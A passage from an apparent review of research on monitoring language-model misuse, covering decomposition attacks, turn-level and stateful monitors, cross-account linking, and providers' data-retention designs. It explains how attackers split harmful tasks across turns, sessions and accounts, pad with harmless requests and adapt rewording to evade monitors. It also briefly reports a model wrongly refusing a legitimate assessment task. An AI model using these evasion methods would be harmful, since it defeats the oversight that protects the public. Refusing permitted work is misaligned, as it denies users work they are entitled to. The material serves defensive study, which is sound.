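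where each $\mu$ is the average rating. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank as transcripts grew and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes rated the harmless transcripts as more suspicious than the malicious ones. This is where the paper's title comes from, since a monitor that loses track of the facts seems to become suspicious of everything. *Classifier Context Rot* warns of the opposite error, that monitors may miss more dangerous actions in long transcripts than tests on short ones suggest. Either error would undermine a monitor that relies on rereading the whole conversation.

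Yang and colleagues propose dividing monitoring between two models. The first reads the full transcript and writes a ledger, a short list of relevant facts such as who received how much. The second rates suspicion using only the ledger. In transcripts above 50,000 tokens, this raised Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. It also solved a problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had refused to assess 80% to 100% of the transcripts with split payments, apparently because it misclassified the assessment as a request to help with money laundering. The neutral task of extracting facts did not trigger these refusals.

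To build the ledger, the researchers gave the first model a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what to look for. A misuse monitor would lack this advantage because the provider doesn't know in advance which goal the user is pursuing, and a general-purpose ledger might leave out the one fact that matters. Even with tailored prompts, the ledger's neutral wording sometimes removed warning signs that the second model would otherwise have detected.

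Still, other evidence favors having monitors keep a running record over just giving them more text. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only shown more of the history failed to catch the agent, and only one that tracked suspicious evidence as it accumulated succeeded.

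### The turn at which a conversation becomes dangerous

A monitor that eventually recognises an attack may do so after the user has everything needed. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore try to identify the exact turn at which a conversation becomes dangerous. Before each answer goes out, their monitor, TurnGate, reads the earlier conversation $h_{t-1}$, the new question $q_t$ and the proposed answer $\tilde r_t$. For a harmful goal $g$, they define the closure turn as

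$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde r_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

where Suff equals 1 if the information is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal. In a harmless conversation this never happens, and $t^*$ is infinite. The ideal monitor passes every answer before $t^*$ and blocks the one at $t^*$.

The definition depends on the model's answers as well as the user's questions. If the model answers the same questions only in general terms, the conversation may never become dangerous. A monitor that reads only the questions cannot distinguish that conversation from a dangerous one.

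To get training examples, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cyber security against commercial models. It tried several questions at each turn and went back to an earlier point when the model refused or said nothing useful. An automatic evaluator recorded the turn at which the attacker had enough information. The researchers also generated harmless conversations that used the same technical vocabulary. The dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, from 400 starting requests of each kind.

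They then trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters in two stages. It first learned from labelled turns, and then reinforcement learning adjusted it according to a reward for each decision:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} u_{\text{ben}} & \text{pass before } t^* \\ -c_{\text{miss}} & \text{pass at } t^* \\ u_{\text{hit}} & \text{block at } t^* \\ -c_{\text{early}}\,(1-\phi) & \text{block before } t^* \\ -c_{\text{fp}} & \text{block a harmless conversation} \end{cases}$$

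The quantity $\phi$ gives partial credit for a block that narrowly misses the closure turn, $t^*$. In one version, it is the blocking turn divided by $t^*$, so a block at turn 4 earns 0.8 if $t^*$ is 5.

The table shows results on conversations built from starting requests that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at the closure turn | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
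|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and answers | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2 as Chen and colleagues' sequential monitor | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Small model trained on labels for whole conversations | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| Small model trained on labelled turns | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate (the same, plus reinforcement learning) | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

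The sequential monitor does far worse here than in Pramod and colleagues' test, even when it uses a strong model. The most likely reason is the data. The harmless conversations here share their subject and vocabulary with the attacks, whereas those in DecomposedHarm are ordinary tasks. The attacks also come from a search that kept only those that got past a commercial model's refusals. The 94% recall on the easier test is therefore a poor guide to how well the same design would detect careful questioning about a dangerous subject.

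Labels for individual turns helped. A model trained without them, only on whole conversations, learned to block early and frequently, and blocked 39% of harmless users. Reinforcement learning then halved the misses, but most of that gain came from blocking sooner, as early blocks rose by 13 percentage points and correctly timed blocks by 7.

The results give less support to the argument for reading the answers. GPT-5.2 missed nearly twice as many attacks when it read questions and answers as when it read only questions in the sequential monitor. Answers may still be useful, because the two setups used different prompts and the sequential monitor blocked twice as many harmless conversations. But the main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without the answers, so TurnGate's lead could come mostly from its training.

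TurnGate needs to read the complete proposed answer before it decides, so a chat service would have to hold each answer back until then. Shen and colleagues describe the added delay per turn as negligible, but that covers only the time the small monitor takes to run.

TurnGate was less reliable against an automated attacker that could respond to its blocks. The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals with five attempts and nearly 68% with 25. Other monitors did worse, but a provider would have to act on the account long before the twenty-fifth attempt. TurnGate also missed more attacks on subjects it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cyber security, it missed 50% of attacks, compared with 21% after training on cyber security itself. In the other direction, misses rose from 12% to 41%. A monitor that misses more than twice as many attacks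 outside its training subject needs new training data for every kind of harm the provider cares about, though the researchers call the loss of performance moderate.

### The harm window

A chatbot attack succeeds when the user has enough information, but an agent can do harm at several points in a long task. Pramod and colleagues therefore replace the single closure turn with an interval, the harm window. It opens at $E$, the first message in which the agent commits to a concretely harmful action. It closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, when the agent carries out the user's overall goal:

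$$W = [E,\ O_{\text{exec}}]$$

$O$, the message in which the agent commits to that overall goal, lies in between. A monitor gets credit for a harmful transcript only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one transcript, a user who wants to steal financial data from a fictional company, InnovateCorp, spreads the steps across messages numbered 0 to 71. Harmless requests separate some of the steps.

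| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a search for public information about the company | early |
| 14 | Drafts an email meant to trick staff into revealing their passwords | early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email ($E$) | timely |
| 32 | Sends it | timely |
| 41–44 | Collects the replies, which contain passwords | timely |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | timely |
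| 67 | Commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker ($O$) | timely |
| 68 | Mails it ($O_{\text{exec}}$) | timely |
| 71 | Reports that the task is complete | late |

The window's boundaries are debatable. Many providers would forbid the email at message 14 even if no one sent it, so a flag there could be correct enforcement of their rules. By message 67, the agent has stolen passwords and broken into the portal, yet a flag there earns as much credit as one at message 25. This window is unusually long, at 44 messages, compared with a median of 10 for decomposition attacks. A shorter window leaves less time for damage before a timely flag.

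The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. They include the 1,165 tasks from DecomposedHarm, which Gemma 4 turned into full agent sessions with simulated tools, and 582 versions with harmless requests mixed in. Another 1,644 copy a harmful session up to a certain point and then have the agent refuse. The other 2,828 contain prompt injections. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on these transcripts, of which 14 prompted general models and three used guard models.

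Their main measure of detection is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. If $S$ is the highest score a monitor gives anywhere in a transcript, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{harmful}} > S_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{harmful}} = S_{\text{harmless}})$$

An AUC of 0.95 means that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time, with ties counted as half. Since only each transcript's highest score matters, a monitor can have a high AUC while flagging attacks at the wrong moment. The table gives results on decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The last two columns show results with a false positive rate of up to 10%.

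| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation | the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes that another model call selects | how suspicious the agent's conduct is | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
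| User and tool messages (Chen and colleagues' plainest prompt) | the chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The best monitor caught 93% of attacks but placed its first flag in the window in only half of them. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they set thresholds on separate data, the share of timely flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Timing was much easier for prompt injections, where the agent obeys a single planted instruction. The monitor that judges the agent's latest action placed its first flag in the window in 95% of those cases.

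Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early. Many were on preparatory steps that did no harm by themselves. Flags from the monitor that judges the intent behind the tasks were also counted as too early because it often flags the user's request one message before the agent agrees to it. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors in that comparison.

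For a provider, an early flag on a real attack is far better than a late one because it stops the harm. The false positive rate already accounts for the effect on harmless users. But early flags are harder to act on. A reviewer who opens the case at the first message finds only a search for public information and may close it, and an automatic block at that point would rest on a guess about what the user will ask for next.

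When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a system that interrupts the agent, but a team that reviews accounts would want to know that a user tried to steal passwords, even if the agent refused. A provider that uses one monitor for both purposes needs a way to record the attempt without stopping a session that is already safe.

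The monitor in the top row of the table sees only the agent's current message, yet it catches 78% of these attacks. This seems to contradict the argument that a monitor cannot catch them by reading one message at a time. It probably succeeds because many of the agent's messages are plainly harmful by themselves, such as one announcing that it will email stolen data to an outside address. DecomposedHarm's requests meet the formal definition, because none of them achieves the whole goal, but the resulting actions are often easy to recognise as wrong. Gemma 4 could also see the attacker's goal while it wrote the transcripts, and it sometimes acted on the goal ahead of the user's requests. In a check on 50 transcripts, hiding the goal barely changed one monitor's results, so Gemma's access to it probably explains little of the 78%.

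Other features of the benchmark limit how far its results apply to real traffic. One model generated all the agents' messages and tool outputs, and another, Claude Opus 5, marked where each harm window opened. A second rater, a model from another company, marked exactly the same message in 27 of 40 cases, so the timing scores are quite noisy.

The 10% false positive limit is a more serious obstacle to using these monitors on real traffic. Most of the monitors had a usable threshold at that limit. But when Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2% for Gemma's three main monitors on the two kinds of attack, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts had the highest score those monitors gave. Real traffic requires a far lower rate than 2%, so monitors like these could only select cases for a stricter second check.

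### Tasks built from harmless steps

If many existing test cases contain steps that look harmful by themselves, results on them may overstate how well monitors handle decomposition. Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench in June 2026 to avoid this. They require four things of every task:

- The whole task is plainly harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on one another.
- Each step is harmless when seen alone.
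- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model without safeguards, since an attacker could otherwise use that model and would have no reason to split anything up.

They started with a catalogue of 335 neutral operations in a simulated company, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 attack templates by hand, each a diagram showing which steps need the results of other steps, and filled them with operations from the catalogue. Automatic filtering and a manual check left 253 tasks in eight categories. Almost half of the tasks concern financial crime or tampering with audit records.

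An instruction can look suspicious even when the underlying operation is routine, such as inserting a backdated row into an audit log. A language model therefore rewrote each task as three to nine instructions, six on average, that separate the operation from the details that make it harmful. Three recent guard models labelled about 97% of these instructions harmless when given each one separately.

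The guard models could catch more than 3% of attacks, because each attack gives them several chances to flag an instruction. If each of six instructions had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, the guards would flag at least one in about 17% of attacks. Whether that is useful depends on how often the same guards flag ordinary office work. If they also flag 3% of ordinary instructions, a flag does not help distinguish an attack from ordinary work.

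The agents' results followed the same pattern. Leading closed models refused most of the harmful tasks when given them whole, but very few of the separate instructions. They also completed the separate instructions more reliably because each was simpler than the full task, so the attacks often succeeded.

Kothamasu and colleagues leave defences to future work, so DecompBench does not yet show how well a stateful monitor would handle these attacks. Its instructions do not need a shared conversation history, so an attacker can give each one to a fresh session, a different account or another company's model. None of the monitors above can solve this problem, because even a perfect record of one conversation would contain only a single harmless step.

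## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

When an attacker sends each step of a task from a fresh session, the provider still receives every step and can recognise the task if it works out which requests belong together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who sought remote jobs under false identities and used a model at each stage of recruitment, from cover letters to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, so the provider could recognise the scheme only by examining many sequences of requests together.

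### What connects one request to another

A provider can most easily link sessions by account, since they share a login or API key. It can also link accounts that share a payment card, phone number or identity document. Timing and routing give weaker evidence. For example, one account may become active each time the provider bans another, or several accounts may reach the service through the same relay. Content can also connect requests, such as when two accounts use the same unusual prompt or ask for different steps of the same task.

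Weak signals create many false links because the number of possible links is so large. Among $n$ accounts there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, or about 500 billion for 1 million accounts. Suppose one attacker runs 100 of those accounts, which makes 4,950 true pairs. If all of these share a network address, and so does one unrelated pair in a million, the address would link about 500,000 unrelated pairs, and only 1% of the links would be right. If the provider also requires an independent signal that one unrelated pair in a thousand shares, about 500 wrong links remain and 91% are right. Real signals are rarely independent, however. Colleagues in one laboratory share an address, working hours and a subject, so the people most likely to look like one attacker on one signal will often look like one on the others.

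Clustering starts with content and adds the other signals later. After a system such as Anthropic's Clio finds a suspicious cluster, investigators can check whether its accounts also share payment details, active hours or routes, and read summaries of each account's other activity before banning anyone. Brown and colleagues point out that Anthropic has published no quantitative evaluation of how well Clio finds coordinated abuse. The spam operation Clio exposed shows that the method can work, but not how many such operations it misses.

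### A memory for each user

To measure detection across sessions, Brown and colleagues needed tasks that an attacker would have a reason to split. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to be more harmful and more difficult. They kept a question only if strong models agreed on the answer, Claude models refused it, and weaker open models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 questions in biology, and the team made another 15 in cyber security. The researchers took agreement among the strong models as a sign that an answer was correct, and no expert confirmed the answers.

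GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the most successful of four jailbreaks. The figure rose to 50.6% when a weak model split the questions, sent the pieces to GPT-5 and combined the replies. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. The gain depends on how well the attacker's own model can already answer the questions. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, scored 73% both with and without GPT-5.

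The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell pieces of the refused questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which the Claude models had almost never refused. Llama Guard 3, reading one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the data raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89, but the pieces were still harder to detect than the jailbreaks.

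Brown and colleagues next judged users instead of individual prompts. A monitor that rereads a user's most recent requests works if half of them are harmful, but an attacker can evade it by sending enough harmless requests that the harmful ones are no longer among the most recent. Their monitor therefore keeps a buffer of up to 30 prompts per user, the ones that scored highest for harm out of as many as 400. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user as a whole looks harmful.

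A rough calculation shows why the buffer helps but is not enough. Suppose an attacker hides 10 harmful prompts among 390 harmless ones, and the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.76. The last 30 prompts would contain 0.75 harmful ones on average, while the 30 highest-scoring prompts would contain about three. The buffer would therefore give the judge about four times as many harmful prompts, but about 90% of the prompts in it would still be harmless.

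The buffer raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the fine-tuned Llama Guard as judge. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because that model is better at detecting what 30 separate prompts have in common. Padding with harmless requests still considerably increased false positives for every classifier. An AUC of 0.86 is also far too low for traffic in which one user in many thousands is an attacker.

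The test is harder than real traffic in one respect, because all the harmless prompts concern hazardous subjects too. It also lacks the clues that the order and timing of requests would give in a real history, because the researchers built each user by drawing prompts at random.

The buffer works only if the provider can tie all of an attacker's requests to one user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can rotate accounts, but argue that each new account takes effort and needs a means of payment, that banks' identity checks limit the supply, and that the rotation may look abnormal. Anthropic has found pools of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which suggests that these obstacles do not stop a well-organised group.

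### Linking by content alone

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which the provider has no trustworthy account data. All users' requests arrive in one anonymous stream, and the system has to link them by their content.

Ordinary measures of similarity fail at this because the steps of one task may concern quite different subjects. TwinGate therefore uses two encoders, small models that turn a text into an embedding, or vector. One is a standard model that compares texts by their meaning. The researchers trained the other to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful goal. For a harmful request $i$ with vector $z_i$, training minimises

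$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other requests with the same goal, the sum in the denominator covers every other request in the training batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss depends on similarity. The loss falls when requests with one harmful goal move together and everything else moves away from them. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from the harmful ones without pulling them towards each other. This matters because the system blocks requests that lie close together. When the researchers grouped harmless requests as well, performance collapsed. They also included the complete harmful goal in training, so that two steps with no obvious connection could both move towards it.

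TwinGate compares each new request with every stored one. If the standard encoder finds a near-duplicate, the new request gets the same verdict as the old one. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if the specially trained encoder finds any earlier request close enough to it. The opening request of an attack usually passes because no stored request matches it yet.

The dataset's roughly 3.6 million requests consist of steps split from 8,681 harmful goals and about 250,000 harmless ones, plus about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests. The same three models split both kinds of goal, so writing style does not show which goals are harmful. On goals that were not in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one step of more than 76% of attacks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a version of the test with a single set of steps per goal, the first block came on average at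 step 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

Sun and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' sequential monitor and found that it flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, nearly 100 times as many as TwinGate at the same recall. The comparison is hardly fair, because Chen and colleagues built the monitor to follow one user, and in this test its window held requests from unrelated people.

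TwinGate also remained effective against attackers who adapted to it. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time without a defence succeeded about 9% of the time against TwinGate, partly because its failed attempts stayed in TwinGate's memory and made later ones easier to match. Rewording every request raised this to 16%, and optimising requests with full access to TwinGate's encoder raised it to 18%. Attempts to poison the memory so that TwinGate would block ordinary users had no noticeable effect.

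The false positive rate is the main obstacle to using TwinGate at a large provider. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.2% rate would wrongly block 20,000 requests, four times as many as Anthropic's production system would refuse in total. The rate could also rise with the size of the memory, because each stored request is another chance of a false match. The test portion was about a tenth of the dataset, so TwinGate compared a typical request there with perhaps 180,000 earlier ones. If every stored request had the same independent chance of causing a false match, a memory of 10 million would raise the rate from 0.2% to about 10%, though this is a crude extrapolation. A stricter threshold would limit the increase but miss more attacks.

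The harmful goals may also be too easy. They come from public test sets such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and Brown and colleagues found that weak models without safeguards can already do most of the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench. An attacker with a difficult project might split it into steps that are more technical and closer to legitimate research. TwinGate's results show that content alone can link requests surprisingly well, but a provider could not safely let TwinGate block traffic without a further check.

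### Merging the wrong people and splitting the right one

A provider that links too little activity will see one attacker as several harmless users, while one that links too much can see several harmless users as one attacker. Both effects can be large. In the earlier example, where each of an attack's requests also appears in 1% of harmless conversations, a monitor that sees four of them together can put the probability of an attack at about 99%. If the attacker sends the four from separate accounts that the provider fails to link, the probability for each account rises only to 0.01%.

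Now suppose the provider wrongly merges 50 harmless users because they share an office network. The chance that at least one of them has sent a given one of the four requests is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

and the chance that the group has sent all four is about 2.4%, compared with one in 100 million for a single harmless user. The monitor would treat one such group in 40 as near-certain attackers, although nobody in it did anything wrong. If the provider also lets links form chains, so that A joins C because both resemble B, one wrong link can merge two whole groups.

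Monitors may also need to separate the activity within a single account, because more than one person may be using it. When someone uses a stolen API key, their harmful requests are mixed with the owner's ordinary ones, which makes the misuse harder to detect and makes the owner look responsible. A reseller's account may serve hundreds of customers, so banning it for one customer's misuse would cut off all the others.

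Requiring more evidence to link accounts or sessions reduces false links but misses more real ones, the same tradeoff as raising a classifier's threshold. The right balance depends on how the provider uses the links. Weak evidence can be enough to choose which accounts investigators should read next, but a provider needs much stronger evidence before it closes every account in a group. TwinGate blocks single requests and cannot identify their senders, so a wrong link harms a user less than a ban would, but an attacker can continue after being blocked.

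### Thirty days of stored conversations

These methods compare new requests with old ones, so the provider has to keep some information about the old ones. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, which the company can correlate only if it stores the data for a meaningful period.

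The memory can hold vectors instead of text. TwinGate stores two vectors and a verdict for each request. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about 6 million requests, or some 14 hours of the hypothetical provider's traffic, so 30 days would take about 50 processors. Sun and colleagues cut the memory to a quarter of its size by merging similar entries, with little loss even when attackers spaced their steps as far apart as possible. But an investigator still needs the original conversation to check whether a flag is right.

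Zero data retention rules out linking activity across sessions and accounts, so when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ended zero retention for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage. Anthropic deletes the data after that period unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention, and Anthropic promised not to train on the data it kept.

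Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic conceded in a report that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing confidential data with Anthropic conflicted with their privacy obligations. Customers told Anthropic that adding a company that stores their data means they must notify all of their own clients and amend contracts. Many are also subject to rules about who may read material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic could not simply open a flagged conversation.

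OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored data to the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November.

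In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For nearly three months, it therefore went without stored data from those customers, though it had called such data necessary in June. It may have judged that large, known companies posed little risk for so short a time, but the decision also shows how hard it is for one provider to keep an unpopular safeguard when a rival offers service without it.

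### Two designs that leave the data with the customer

The two systems now resemble each other closely:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service |
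| Who sees a flag | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer gets a case file, and Anthropic gets an alert without the conversation |
| Who acts on it | OpenAI can decide on enforcement, and the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer investigates, decides how to respond and reports back |

Metz reports that Anthropic's software examines the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans. When it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi writes that each case includes the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, which a company can feed into its existing security software. Anthropic's example of what the system should detect is an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents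 and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

The customer has less control over the data than the table suggests. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. The alerts also leave out the prompts and answers, so to learn what happened, a reviewer probably has to find the conversation in the company's separate logs, if it keeps any. According to the documentation, the protection also does not automatically cover data stored through some other features, such as uploaded files and batch job results.

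OpenAI's public description of its design has more gaps. In its August announcement, OpenAI does not explain how the system decides that two interactions are related, how long the content must remain available, or how the company would measure errors. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives beyond letting customers appeal. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but it is unclear whether it has appeared. Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much misuse either system would find.

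It is also uncertain how far either system can link activity between customers. An attacker using keys stolen from two companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage. OpenAI mentions coordination across accounts as a risk, and Anthropic originally justified retention by the need to compare accounts, but neither explains whether its software can compare content held under different customers' keys. If it cannot, the provider would have to connect the accounts from alerts alone, and the activity in each account may not be enough to trigger one.

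### What each side gives up

The privacy objection to the June policy rests on concrete risks. When misuse is rare, most flags are false, so most of the conversations that a provider's reviewers open belong to innocent people. A central store of every customer's prompts is also a valuable target for thieves, and customers have to trust the provider to keep its promises about how the store is used. Moving storage and review to the customer removes much of this risk for a bank or a hospital, whose own staff already have clearance to read the material.

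The provider's software still reads everything and sends signals back, so customers need to trust the provider. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads work on this infrastructure, proposes replacing policy promises with technical guarantees. Confidential computing runs programs in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Tetali names software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. Updates are difficult because a detector needs frequent retraining to keep up with new attacks, and customers must verify each new version.

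The review also costs money, which the customer now pays. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm's security team now has to assign people to review the alerts. A bank can probably do this well, because its team knows which employees work on penetration tests and can see within minutes that a login came from the wrong country, whereas an outside reviewer would have to guess. For stolen keys and dishonest employees, probably the most likely kinds of misuse at such a company, sending alerts to the customer may work better than sending them to the provider.

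The safety objection is strongest when the customer is the one misusing the model. If the zero-retention service in the chikungunya case had used Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with the research platform as the customer, the alert about suspicious virology would have gone to the developers who had built a way around Claude's refusals. They would have learned which work triggered the alert and could have changed it.

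Anthropic would also have received an alert, but without the conversation it could not have checked the operator's explanation. If one alert in 100 is real, an honest customer will dismiss 99 of every 100, so a dishonest customer that dismisses all of them looks almost the same. The provider can look for customers with unusually many alerts, but a legitimate virology laboratory will also have many. In the actual case, Anthropic exposed the network by following one blocked request into the developers' other accounts, whose content it could read. It could not do that with conversations encrypted with the customer's keys.

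OpenAI's design handles this problem somewhat better in principle, because the company reserves the right to act on the signal alone. But the signal contains only a category and a severity, which is weak evidence for cutting off a business. If OpenAI acts on every serious alert, it will mostly punish innocent customers, but if it waits for the customer to share the content, a guilty one can refuse. OpenAI could count a refusal against the customer, though an honest law firm may have no right to hand over a client's documents.

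The risk therefore depends largely on which customers get this arrangement. Both companies restrict it to eligible customers, and some customers, such as large banks, are unlikely to use the model to build a biological weapon. The risk is greater with resellers and platforms that offer the model to users the provider doesn't know. Anthropic says it is working to support third-party services whose own customers qualify, which would extend the checks to the model's end users. A trusted outsider with the right to read flagged conversations could settle disputed cases without giving the provider general access, but neither company's announcement includes such a role.

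## When accounts cannot be linked

Every method of linking sessions or accounts needs some trace that connects them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examines what a provider can still do when an attacker leaves no such trace. The lead author also led the work on TwinGate, so the paper partly tests the author's own earlier idea.

### Two worlds with the same traffic

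Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of software, each of which is also useful in ordinary work. The provider receives one request for each piece, from three accounts with no visible connection. The requests could come from a single attacker who controls all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer, or from three unrelated programmers who each want one piece. The requests, accounts, times and network routes are identical in both cases, so a monitor that uses only this information will treat both the same way. It will either let the requests through, which helps the attacker in the first case, or block them, which turns away harmless users in the second.

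A better classifier would not help, because the model's answers, its activations and any scores computed from them all derive from the same requests, so they are the same in both worlds. Sun and colleagues give their theoretical monitor a complete memory, unlimited computing power and exact information about what each request provides, but it still cannot determine who will combine the answers.

This proves that monitoring cannot establish with certainty which of the two worlds is real, but not that they are equally likely. If three new accounts ask for complementary parts of one obscure tool within an hour, coincidence is a poor explanation. The researchers therefore need a stronger assumption to work out what must be given up for protection. They must assume that, for each step, some harmless users want the same thing as the attacker, and that nothing the provider can see makes the attacker's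 request look more suspicious than theirs.

The assumption is plausible for steps that many users ask about. If 1% of the hypothetical provider's 10 million daily exchanges ask for a particular step, the provider receives about 70 such requests a minute. Requests for all the common steps of a task will then arrive close together whether or not anyone is attacking.

### What it costs to block a step

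Suppose the attacker gets one attempt at each step, and $c_i$ harmless requests are indistinguishable from the attacker's request for step $i$. To block the attacker's request with probability $x$, the provider has to block an average of $x\,c_i$ harmless ones. One missing step ruins the task, so the provider does best to concentrate on the step that the fewest harmless users want. Let $D$ be that smallest number, added up over all the tasks the provider wants to prevent, and $B$ the number of harmless requests it is willing to block. If the tasks have no steps in common, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

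$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

Take a task with four steps and a provider that tolerates blocking 1% of similar harmless requests. If it blocks each of the attacker's four requests independently at that rate, all four pass with a probability of

$$0.99^4 \approx 96\%$$

Concentrating blocks on one step hardly helps when all four steps are equally common. If there are 100 harmless requests for each step, a 1% budget allows four of the 400 to be blocked, and using all four blocks on one step stops 4% of attacks. But if only 4 of the 400 harmless requests concerned one of the steps, the provider could block that step for everyone within the same budget, and no attack would succeed.

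### Why regular customers make defence easier

The formula assumes that the accounts themselves reveal nothing. But harmless users may return from accounts the provider recognises, while the attacker uses a new one each time. The provider can then block an unfamiliar account's first request for a sensitive step and allow requests from accounts with a history. A company that makes 200 such requests from one account loses only the first, or 0.5% of them. If every harmless request also came from a new account, the same rule would block them all.

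Sun and colleagues calculated what share of harmless requests a provider must block to stop every attack, using 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same steps. When all the harmless requests for a step came from one stable group, the provider had to block about 0.8% of them, or one per task. When every harmless user arrived through a fresh, indistinguishable account, it had to block 17.5%. Across 800 random arrangements between these extremes, the median attack success rate was 80% when the provider could block at most 1% of harmless requests. If attackers can try again after being blocked, recognisable groups no longer give the provider an advantage.

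No public data show which arrangement is closest to real traffic. Business customers probably resemble the stable groups, while consumer accounts include many newcomers. A provider could measure this by checking how many requests for a sensitive step come from accounts that have made similar requests before.

### The test on 91 tasks

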